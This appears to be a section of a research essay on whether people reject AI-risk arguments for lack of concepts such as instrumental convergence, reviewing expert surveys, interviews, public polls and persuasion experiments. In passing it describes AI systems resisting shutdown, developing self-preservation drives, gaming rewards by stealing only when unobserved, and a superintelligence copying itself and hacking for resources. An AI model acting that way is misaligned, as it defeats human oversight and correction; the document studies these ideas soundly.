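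Machines can now draft such maps cheaply. Bogdan (2026), in *Atom Learning Model (ALM)*, describes a system that read 757 pages of school mathematics and produced 1,934 skills and 4,616 links between them, for at most £1,230. A check of the whole map found three circular prerequisites. In one, working out powers required working out roots, which required working out powers. The system composed questions for 373 children over seven weeks, but it never gave them one more than two prerequisite steps deep. Bogdan says this leaves untested the system's main premise, that a question is hard because of the number of underlying skills a child lacks. A language model could draft a map for AI risk in an afternoon, but its links would be guesses. Steiner and Hochweber (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory*, had six models name every correct next step in short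 mathematics courses. The models succeeded 61 percent of the time without a map and 96 percent with one.

Most of what a real map requires is missing for AI risk. There are no agreed types of problem for the concepts, and no records of how thousands of people answered them. Expert advice exists, but it was written for other purposes. *AI alignment*, an overview on Arbital, recommends that people who want to study the field begin with probability and decision theory, including the coherence arguments for expected utility. That may be good preparation for research, but the basic argument doesn't need expected utility. *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* charts disputed hypotheses to help researchers find their disagreements. It leaves out orthogonality as uncontroversial within AI safety, but a newcomer's map would need to include it.

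Existing surveys don't provide the data needed to identify people's knowledge states. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked participants to rate their familiarity with terms such as instrumental convergence, from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well", but identifying a knowledge state requires answers to problems. A problem on instrumental convergence might describe an AI's aim and ask whether being switched off would interfere with that aim. One version could describe an AI that has to count the birds in a forest for a year, and another an AI that sorts one photograph and then has nothing left to do.

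Even correct answers would not show which concept a student used to reach them. Rowbottom raised this objection against tests of threshold concepts. Knowledge space theory originally avoided the issue because it defined a student's state by the problems they can solve and made no claims about the skills involved. *Algorithms for the adaptive assessment of procedural knowledge and skills* describes a later extension that adds those skills. Researchers would need this extension if they wanted to use a map of AI risk to draw conclusions about concepts as well as answers.

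### Mastering an argument and accepting it

The theory's main limit is that it describes mastery of problems with right answers. A teacher can mark a solution to a quadratic equation, but nobody can yet mark an answer to whether future AI systems will have dangerous aims. Each item on the seven-item map is therefore an ability to explain or apply a step. A critic who has mastered all seven has an empty outer fringe, meaning no items left to learn, but may still think the conclusion has a 1 percent chance of being true.

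Research on evolution education distinguishes understanding from acceptance. *Teaching genetics prior to teaching evolution improves evolution understanding but not acceptance* (Mead, Hejmadi and Hurst, 2017) defines understanding as knowing a subject and being able to apply it, and acceptance as agreeing with it. In a large trial in British schools, both rose after teaching, but the correlation between them was weak. Teaching genetics first produced a larger gain in understanding than teaching evolution first, but no larger gain in acceptance. Other studies differ on how closely the two are related. *Understanding and acceptance of the theory of evolution in high school students* cites several that found a significant relationship, and others in which students accepted evolution readily but understood little of it.

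Test questions can also measure acceptance instead of knowledge without anyone noticing. *Conflation between knowledge and acceptance may contribute to the knowledge gap* (Hodson, Bourne and colleagues, 2026) measured knowledge of evolution by how strongly people agreed with statements about it. Among highly religious Christian students in an introductory biology class, scores rose substantially when the researchers put "according to science" in front of the statements. Some students had apparently known the scientific answer but withheld it because they disagreed. Similarly, a test that asks people whether they agree that "a superintelligent AI would resist being switched off" would count a well-informed sceptic as ignorant and give full marks to the woman who trusted Hinton on the radio. A better question is why, according to the argument, such an AI would resist.

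The mathematics doesn't require right answers. *New Perspectives in the Adaptive Assessment of Depression* applies it to a questionnaire with items such as "I am stressed by feelings of guilt". Researchers could similarly record which premises people accept and find out which combinations occur. But the result probably wouldn't be a learning space. In a learning space, any two people's combined knowledge is also a possible state. This is reasonable for skills, which don't contradict each other, but beliefs sometimes do. For example, one sceptic may think that training gives AI systems exactly the aims their developers intended, and another that trained systems never have stable aims, but nobody could consistently hold both views.

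## Surveys and interviews on who knows the concepts and who accepts the argument

Nobody has yet tested people with a map like that, so the best evidence on whether those who know the concepts are more likely to accept the argument comes from surveys and interviews. The most direct evidence is a survey in which Severin Field, then on an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge, asked 111 AI experts how well they knew certain terms and whether they agreed with nine statements about AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* suggests that scepticism about AI risk may stem more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with its premises, but the survey results only weakly support this.

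### Which terms the experts knew

Field emailed 1,090 people. Most had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and the rest included around 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from the same fellowship. Roughly 10 percent answered. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent in AI safety. With such a low response rate, the sample could differ a good deal from the profession, especially if people with strong views on AI risk were more willing to reply.

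The table gives the share who had never heard of each term or had only heard of it.

| Term | Rough meaning | All experts | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests reliably | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | Different final goals lead to similar intermediate goals | 63% | 70% |
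| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having AI do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 80% |
| Machine learning algorithms | Procedures by which programs learn from data | 0% | 0% |
| Logistic regression | A standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome | 2% | 0% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data | 43% | 26% |
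| Markov random fields | A way to model how many uncertain quantities depend on each other | 41% | 44% |

The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 21 percent as the share of experts who had heard of instrumental convergence. That is the share who knew it "a fair amount" or "well". Another 16 percent knew it a little, and the remaining 63 percent includes both those who chose "Heard of it" and those who had never heard of it. So at least 37 percent had heard of the term, and the true figure is higher if anyone chose "Heard of it".

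Knowing a term is also different from understanding the concept. In the same survey, 43 percent of experts barely knew "empirical risk minimization", although it is the textbook name for a routine way of fitting a model to training data. Many presumably knew the idea but not the name. Omohundro's nephew, who could explain why a chess robot would resist being unplugged, would have ticked "Never heard of it" for instrumental convergence. People can also use a term fluently without understanding it.

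Fifty-one percent of the experts agreed with one of the nine statements, that self-preservation and control drives will "spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AIs. At most 37 percent knew the term "instrumental convergence" even slightly. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14 percent of the sample agreed without knowing the term. Some of them may have worked out the reasoning for themselves, while others may have imagined that AIs would have a survival instinct.

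### How much a correlation of −0.23 explains

The more familiar the experts were with instrumental convergence, the less they tended to agree that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". The correlation was −0.23. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one answer that goes with variation in the other:

(−0.23)² ≈ 0.05.

Familiarity with the term accounts for about 5 percent of the differences in opinion. An expert one standard deviation more familiar with it than average would be expected to score only about 0.27 points lower on a five-point scale. In a sample of 111, chance alone makes the estimate rough, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between −0.05 and −0.40.

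A handful of safety researchers may account for most of the correlation. Their average answers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that there were only seven of them. They presumably knew the term, since most came from the safety fellowship, and they averaged 1.57 on whether the risks are overstated, compared with about 3.3 for everyone else. If all seven gave themselves the top rating for familiarity, and familiarity had nothing to do with worry among the other respondents, the correlation across the whole sample would still be about −0.2, given the overall spread of the answers. It would then show only that AI safety researchers know the vocabulary of their field and worry about AI, which would be unsurprising. Recalculating the correlation without them would show whether any connection remains among ordinary machine learning researchers.

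Field also compared people who knew a term fairly well or better with those who didn't. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the others. The gap is large, but only about 25 people knew the term, so the 15 percent is three or four people, and the 25 probably included the safety researchers. The gap was smaller for instrumental convergence. Among those familiar with it, 29 percent thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

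Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that learning the concepts makes people worry. People who are already worried about AI have a reason to read about it and will pick up the terms on the way, while those who think the subject is silly won't. Or people may learn the terms from friends and colleagues who also pass on their opinions.

### Tools and agents

Field argues that the experts divide into two world views. In the first, AI is a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can switch off, and talk of catastrophe is overstated. In the second, AI is an uncontrollable agent, more like a species than software, that will develop its own drives and that researchers should worry about. Experts who held one belief in a set tended to hold the others, and those with the tool view wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. The survey defined AGI as AI better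 at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

The averages below run from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement.

| Statement, shortened | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that people should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
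| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
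| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

"Two world views" overstates what the correlations can show. They don't divide experts into two groups, just as the correlation between height and weight doesn't divide people into two body types. At least 20 percent of the experts held views from both sets, since 43 percent called the risks overstated and 77 percent said technical researchers should be concerned about them. These views are consistent, because a person can believe that the loudest warnings are exaggerated and that the problem still deserves attention.

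The three groups in the table hardly differ on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, the statement closest to instrumental convergence. They differ widely on whether people can always turn AIs off, whether AGI is near enough to matter, and whether existing methods can produce it. If this pattern is real, teaching academics about instrumental convergence would do little to bring their views closer to those of safety researchers, because they already half accept its conclusion. They doubt that such systems are coming soon or that people couldn't stop them. However, seven safety researchers are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the answers about how far away AGI is are probably out of date.

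### What 97 researchers said in 2022

Unlike surveys, interviews make it possible to ask people why they disagree. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine learning researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. All but five came from lists of people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, another leading conference. ChatGPT came out that November, so the interviews are now mainly of historical interest. Thirty of the 97 said at some point in the interview that AI able to replace people in all current jobs would never arrive.

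Gates described an AI chief executive that is told to maximize profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Developers might struggle to turn these instructions into something a system can optimize. Gates asked what the researchers thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Fifty-five said at some point that the argument was valid. At least 18 people called it both valid and invalid at different points, so for many of them these were first thoughts.

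Of the researchers Gates questioned, 76 percent had heard of AI safety, but only 41 percent had heard of AI alignment. About 30 of the 55 who accepted the argument had not heard of alignment. That works out to roughly 63 percent acceptance among those who had heard of it and 53 percent among those who hadn't. With groups this small, the ten-point gap could easily be chance. If lack of background were the main obstacle, the gap should have been much wider. However, Gates explained the idea to everyone before asking about it, so the newcomers had some background by then. If that is why the gap was small, an explanation of a minute or two was enough to supply most of the missing background, at least for listeners with this much technical training.

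Accepting the arguments seems to have depended more on expecting advanced AI at all than on having heard of alignment. Nearly everyone who found the arguments valid thought such AI would arrive eventually, while some who expected it still rejected the arguments. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were also more likely to accept them, with a correlation of magnitude 0.37. The analysts ran many such comparisons without correcting for the chance that some would look significant by luck, but the result gives little reason to think that only less accomplished researchers accept the arguments.

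Five to six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. In their replies, 51 percent said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work. A "lasting effect" could mean more worry, less worry or a new interest, and people may have answered generously because Gates had taken the trouble to follow up.

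The interview data have weaknesses too. Someone other than Gates did most of the labelling of the transcripts, knowing what the study was about, and nobody checked all the labels. Gates also skipped some questions when a researcher seemed bored or annoyed, so the sceptics' answers are probably less complete than the others'.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, many of them chosen because they had worked on AI that improves AI. The interviewers gave each participant a definition of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an ever faster pace. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Participants disagreed about how soon it would come and what governments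 should do, and academics were more sceptical than researchers at the leading companies that progress would become explosive. Unfamiliarity with the concept can't explain these disagreements, since everyone had been given the definition. The proportions are weak evidence of what researchers in general think, because 157 of the 182 people invited didn't take part.

### Sorting the objections

People may be sceptical of arguments for AI risk because they lack a concept, deny a premise, or think other problems matter more. Their objections are therefore better evidence of a missing concept than the number of sceptics is.

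Gates's interviews and the free answers in Field's survey each supply a list of objections. The two lists aren't fully independent, because Field drew the nine statements from 42 of Gates's transcripts. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) compiled a third list from newspapers, blogs and interviews. They set out three common objections as numbered premises and conclusions, and found all three inadequate. One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI, so sceptics might want an independent assessment.

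Swoboda and colleagues examine what they call the "Distraction Argument", that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Such talk supposedly does this by feeding hype and investment, giving technology executives too much say over policy, letting companies steer discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. Swoboda and colleagues reply that attention isn't a fixed quantity and that there is little evidence for these effects. In 2024, for example, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They concede that there may be some trade-offs. The objection is about what people should discuss, so a person could make it while believing every premise of the AI risk argument.

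The "Argument from Human Frailty" starts from the claim that AI threatens humanity only through human failings such as recklessness, greed or poor judgement. It concludes that people needn't devote much effort to studying AI takeover, since they already have good reasons to correct those failings. Swoboda and colleagues answer that society can do both, and that studying takeover may be necessary to find out which failings matter. They also see a dilemma in the word "failing". If it has its ordinary meaning, careful researchers working separately might still collectively produce something dangerous. If it covers every decision that ends badly, the claim is true of any technology and isn't informative about AI in particular.

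The "Checkpoints Argument" is that people will have many chances to step in before AI can destroy them. The psychologist Steven Pinker says the way to deal with a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off, but he has since grown more worried, mainly about misuse. Another version is that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity because it would depend on people for electricity and chips. Swoboda and colleagues think checkpoints would help little once a superintelligence exists, since it could copy itself, obtain resources by hacking and prepare for a shutdown. They see more promise in stepping in before it is built, but doubt that developers would recognize the danger in time or agree to stop; no leading company joined the pause proposed in 2023.

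The table sorts these objections together with those from Gates and Field. The sorting involves judgement, because most of the objections are recorded only as a sentence or a label.

| Objection | Source | Most likely kind |
|---|---|---|
| The fear is that AI will become conscious and turn on people, as in films | Field | Missing concept, if the speaker thinks this is the argument |
| Nobody will design the training score in a way that causes the problem | Gates | Denied premise or missing concept |
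| People can switch it off | Swoboda and colleagues | Denied premise or missing concept |
| Developers will solve alignment in the normal course of their work | Gates | Denied premise |
| Testing and oversight will catch the problems | Gates | Denied premise |
| Alignment needn't be perfect | Gates | Denied premise |
| Humans have alignment problems too, so the danger is no greater | Gates | Denied premise |
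| Current methods don't lead to general AI, and language models have no objectives | Field | Denied premise |
| Human failings are the real danger | Swoboda and colleagues | Other priorities, partly a denied premise |
| Companies' unethical use of AI is the more pressing risk | Field | Other priorities |
| Talk of extinction distracts from present harms | Swoboda and colleagues | Other priorities |

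Only the objection about films looks like a clear case of a missing concept, and even that is doubtful. Field had asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, so a safety researcher tired of questions about killer robots could have given the same answer.

It is harder to tell whether a researcher who raises the objection about the training score knows the concept behind the argument. The researcher may have considered how a system can learn a goal that differs from its score and decided that developers will prevent it. Or the researcher may assume that a system will learn to pursue whatever its score rewards, without having considered that the two could differ. An interviewer could find out by describing the agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin, and asking whether a better score would have prevented that. A researcher who answers that the score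 was fine and the training levels were too alike understands the concept.

Schmidt's question about the off switch is ambiguous in the same way. Someone might ask it without having considered that an AI could have a reason to prevent its own shutdown, or after considering this and concluding that the AI would fail. But critics who claim that a superintelligence would protect people because it needs their power stations already have the concept of instrumental convergence. They count humanity among the resources the AI needs, and use the concept to argue against AI risk.

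Most of the recorded objections deny a premise or rank other problems higher. In Gates's interviews, 17 people were more concerned about misuse, and 11 said that other large-scale risks were more dangerous than advanced AI. These objections probably understate how often people lack the concepts, since Gates had just explained the arguments, and people who don't understand a step rarely say so. They also leave out people who have no objection. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* suggests that the field's inaction comes less from a definite belief that AI will go well than from a vague sense that things go well by default, so that nothing needs to change until there is overwhelming evidence. That is one observer's impression, but if it is accurate, the disagreement is about who has the burden of proof, and explaining a concept or defending a premise would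 not settle it.

### Concern among people who don't know the terms

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll, reports that 73 percent of Americans surveyed in September 2026 were at least somewhat concerned that AI systems of the future "could potentially threaten human survival". About half of these people, 38 percent of the whole sample, were very concerned. Only 11 percent weren't concerned at all. We would expect less concern than this if missing concepts made people dismiss AI risk, because the general public should then dismiss it more than anyone.

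Few of these people could probably define instrumental convergence, but the polls can't confirm it. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that runs a podcast, that Pew asks the public about general attitudes and avoids technical terms, even "algorithmic bias".

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five random-sample surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in each. In the latest figures from Pew Research Center (2026), 52 percent of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 9 percent are more excited than concerned. In 2021 the figures were 37 and 18 percent. Nearly all of the rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, and the share has barely moved since. Such a sudden rise looks much more like a reaction to events than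 the result of people working through an argument.

People can worry about human survival without knowing the technical concepts. Some people who have examined the argument's steps may still reject it because they lack a concept it depends on.

Concern also doesn't mean that people accept the argument. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing it. The two answers together imply that at least a quarter of Americans are concerned about human survival but worry more about what people will do with AI than about AI acting on its own. The danger that worries them more, such as a terrorist using a chatbot, hardly depends on the premises about aims and training.

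Technical experience doesn't seem to make much difference to how worried people are either. In a survey by YouGov, 41 percent of Americans were concerned that some technology would end the human race, as were 43 percent of those who had ever worked in the technology industry. The main difference was that people from the industry were less likely to be unsure. Politics matters more. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that since 2023 concern has risen from 42 to 61 percent among liberals and slipped from 45 to 44 percent among conservatives. Liberals probably didn't learn much more than conservatives about concepts such as proxies in those years, so that is unlikely to explain the change.

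Trust is a more likely explanation. When the research firm Engagious (2026) tested messages about AI, it cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The woman who heard Hinton on the radio was also persuaded by who was speaking, and this works only for listeners who trust the speaker. Engagious also found that people supported the six AI policies it described whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so support for regulation doesn't show that someone accepts the argument.

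### How the wording changes the answer

The 73 percent depends heavily on how the question is worded. People can be "concerned" because they think the outcome is likely, or because they think it would be terrible however unlikely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent could sensibly tick "very concerned". The words "could potentially" make it even easier to agree. Far fewer people agree when asked whether extinction is likely. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 percent said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Only 6 percent of those polled put AI among their two most important issues, and nearly all of the 27 percent left it out.

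People who tell a pollster that extinction is likely but rank it below grocery prices may not believe it in the way they believe everyday facts, such as when their rent is due. They may also think that nothing can be done. Or they may have picked up the conclusion without the argument for it, which would leave them worried but with no idea of what to do. The poll can't distinguish between these explanations.

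Surveys of experts have attracted stronger criticism. In its largest survey, AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and half of them answered 5 percent or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes several researchers who objected to the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part after reading them. He said that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that for some, respondents had to assume machines would eventually outdo people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen.

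It is reasonable to ask people to assume something, as Carlsmith's estimate does, but it is a mistake to report the answer without the assumption. A researcher who sees a 50 percent chance that such machines arrive, and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if they do, has given only a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by that route. Van Erven's complaint is more serious for anyone interested in concepts. If a question names no mechanism, respondents can answer it without having one in mind, and the number doesn't show whether they were thinking of runaway agents, engineered viruses or nothing in particular. Dietterich doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis.

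Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it is worth knowing whether AI researchers consider extinction a real concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face raised a different objection, that the organizers left out the main AI ethics conferences, whose members might have answered differently.

One way to test the criticism is to ask researchers about AI without mentioning extinction. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that their answers were very different from the headlines about doom. This supports Dietterich's suspicion that the framing puts extinction into people's minds. But asking for the biggest worry also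 skews the answers, because people tend to name what troubles them now. A researcher who gives extinction a 5 percent chance can still truthfully answer "misinformation".

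## Experiments that give people the argument and measure the change

An experiment can test whether learning the concepts changes people's minds, while a survey can only show whether people who know them worry more than others. If people reject the AI risk argument mainly because they don't know the concepts, a short version of it should persuade few newcomers, because they can't follow it. Teaching them the concepts first should make the same version more persuasive, and those who change their minds should mostly be those who now understand it.

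Several studies have tested short arguments on people, but most had small samples or no control group. Nobody has properly tested whether teaching the concepts first makes a difference.

### An hour at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University on the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches in Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections collected beforehand from colleagues and others. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the views of 89 audience members before and after the event. Both times, they chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming AI companies carry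 on largely unimpeded.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 points |

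The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose by one range, from 50 to 70 percent. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and six went down. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that lopsided would happen about once in 8,500 tries.

The newcomers moved most, whereas we would expect the opposite if they couldn't follow the argument. The fall among experts is much weaker evidence, since it comes from two people who each moved down by about one range.

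Familiarity had no significant correlation with people's estimates before the talk. This counts against one reply open to someone who blames missing concepts, that the better-informed people had already taken the argument into account, because they should then have arrived with higher estimates. After the talk, the people who had known least gave the highest estimates. The audience chose to come, though, and newcomers who attend a talk about a book with that title may already be worried. A better reply is that an hour is long enough to teach the concepts, and the newcomers' estimates moved because they had learned them. Nobody tested what they had learned, so this could be true.

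Newcomers also became more confident in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, the largest rise of any group. Kestin and Soares found that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which they take as a sign that people were genuinely updating their beliefs. But people who understood only half of a fluent talk might respond the same way. The Italian and Mandarin speakers described earlier were also more confident that they understood speech when it sounded familiar.

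Without a control group, the survey can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of an hour with a confident speaker, or from attendees' feeling that they were expected to give a higher number. The speaker also co-wrote both the book and the study. Half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the comparison. And attendees reported their prior familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just changed their mind might well decide that they hadn't known much before, which alone would produce some of the pattern in the table.

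### Paragraphs and headlines

Giving people a single paragraph is a cleaner test of whether short arguments fail with newcomers, because a paragraph can't teach them much. In 2024, Katja Grace and Nathan Young polled about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round, and reported the results in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read either one of the ten arguments on the AI Impacts list or a control text, and then gave a second estimate.

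The arguments raised estimates by about 1.3 percentage points on average. Sixty-five percent of people didn't change their answer, 20 percent raised it and 15 percent lowered it. In a poll of 500, that is roughly 100 people raising their estimate and 75 lowering it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 15.

The short arguments moved few people, as the missing-concepts explanation predicts, but most people don't change their minds about anything after reading one paragraph. A better test is whether arguments that use fewer concepts do better. The argument from expert opinion uses none, and it did worst. As a reader commented under the post, this was probably because the text gave 5 percent as an example of what experts believe, which gave anyone who had started higher a reason to lower their estimate. The arguments that did best were about people losing control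 of their own affairs, for example by developing dangerous tools or letting events move too fast. Those about AI as a rival agent came next. That order would make sense if the idea of a machine with aims were an obstacle, but Americans also told Quinnipiac that they worried more about people misusing AI than about AI acting alone. The order may also be unreliable, since each argument had only about 45 readers.

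Grace and Young introduced the control text, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Readers rated it the third most compelling of the eleven texts, although it came third from bottom at raising estimates. Some of them may have meant that it was a good argument about music. Even so, rating an argument as compelling doesn't show that a reader accepts its conclusion. One participant rated an argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26 percent to zero.

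In an earlier round, each argument had counterarguments printed underneath. Of the 40 people who saw these, 21 lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 didn't change them. Chance would rarely produce that split. People who can't judge an argument for themselves may agree with whatever they read last. Another reader suggested printing a reply under each counterargument to see whether the estimates would go back up.

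Headlines contain even less reasoning than paragraphs, but they can still change what people say about AI. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read five headlines, with opening sentences, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. In two of the experiments, the headlines about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such catastrophes by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

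These effects are small, but because participants were randomly assigned, we can be fairly confident that the headlines caused them. People don't learn about proxies or instrumental convergence from five headlines, so a rise in worry after a talk or an article is poor evidence that the audience understood anything. Other things seem to raise worry too. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, an Oxford master's study of 1,200 Americans, concluded that fear and the credibility of the message were the main things that raised people's sense of the risk.

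The size of the change also depends on the question. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* (Georgiadis, 2023) studied American and Dutch readers for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organization. In a follow-up, *AI x-risk in the news*, typical concern among readers of an item from *The Economist* rose by more than 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. That is a much larger share of the scale than 1.3 points out of 100, but it measures concern, as the Quinnipiac poll did, rather than an estimate of probability.

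Existential Risk Observatory also asks people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and counts those who name AI without a prompt. Its *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* uses this question to track public awareness, and the question works well for that because it doesn't mention AI. It works less well just after someone has read an article about AI and extinction. A comment under *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, a post about a chatbot, reports that 30 to 65 percent of readers typically "converted" by this measure, meaning that they added AI to the list or moved it up, but many of them may only have remembered what they had just read.

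### A text that explains instrumental convergence

The closest thing to an experiment on teaching the concepts is a pilot study that Noah Wilson ran while learning about AI safety. Wilson's friends had often said that AI was only a machine and had no desires, and a brief explanation of agents and instrumental convergence had seemed to help. This gave Wilson the impression that people are sceptical because they don't understand what the risks are.

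In the pilot, 100 Americans each spent about three minutes reading one of four texts and then said how it had affected their concern. The first text reported the views of experts. The second explained instrumental convergence and how AI systems can take goals too literally. The third compared humanity to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The fourth told a story in which people gradually lose control to AI.

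Seventy-nine percent of participants said they had become more concerned. The text on literal goals and instrumental convergence had the smallest effect, with an average score of 1.24, and the story had the largest, at 1.88. Differences this large between the four texts could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18), so the pilot gives no real evidence that explaining a concept works better or worse than telling a story.

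A larger version of the same study wouldn't settle the matter, because the texts don't separate concepts from plain argument. The story teaches reward gaming when it explains that an AI punished for stealing may learn to steal only when nobody is looking. The eight-year-old has to choose between candidates who all behave well at interview, which teaches much the same thing. The text on instrumental convergence says that language models maximize a utility function and calls a thermostat an agent with a goal, though Carlsmith's definition excludes thermostats. If that text did do worse, the fault might lie in its explanation rather than in the concept. The study also had no control group that read about something else, and a fifth of the readers were Wilson's friends and family. Asking people whether a text about catastrophe has made them more concerned also invites them to say yes.

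People may also believe a message without wanting to do anything about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked for messages about AI that would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. They showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from a pool of 18, and asked which were the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about extinction did worst.

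Trippenbach and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that people avoid thinking about death. They also suggest that people badly underestimate exponential growth, so a story about AI that improves itself faster and faster feels unreal to them. This reason is close to the missing-concepts explanation, but the experiment compared only themes and didn't teach anyone about exponential growth. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite research in which people who knew about the bias still had it.

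### Readings for researchers

Machine learning researchers have fewer facts to learn than the public, so a short text has a better chance of supplying whatever else they lack. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the survey described in the last section, included an experiment of this kind. Participants rated the nine statements about AI, read a passage that took under five minutes, and rated the statements again. The software randomly gave them one of four passages:

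- an excerpt from *Of Myths and Moonshine*, in which Stuart Russell sets out the worry about misaligned AI
- part of Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an older warning that is mostly about other technologies
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of rapid progress in the near future
- a *Wired* article about preventing misuse of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor extinction and served as the baseline.

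Participants found Russell's passage the most convincing. Their agreement with the nine statements shifted slightly towards concern, but no passage had a statistically significant effect. Field suggests that people with settled world views may resist changing them. Only 87 of the 111 participants got past the reading, which leaves about 22 per passage. A test that small could easily miss a modest effect, so it can't show that the readings failed, let alone why.

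The participants' comments are more informative. Two of the four objections that Field published criticize extending a trend line into the future. One reader points out that by the same logic, transistors would eventually become smaller than physics allows. A third reader complains that there is "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". These readers understood the passage's claims but thought they were badly supported, so a lesson on instrumental convergence wouldn't have answered their objections.

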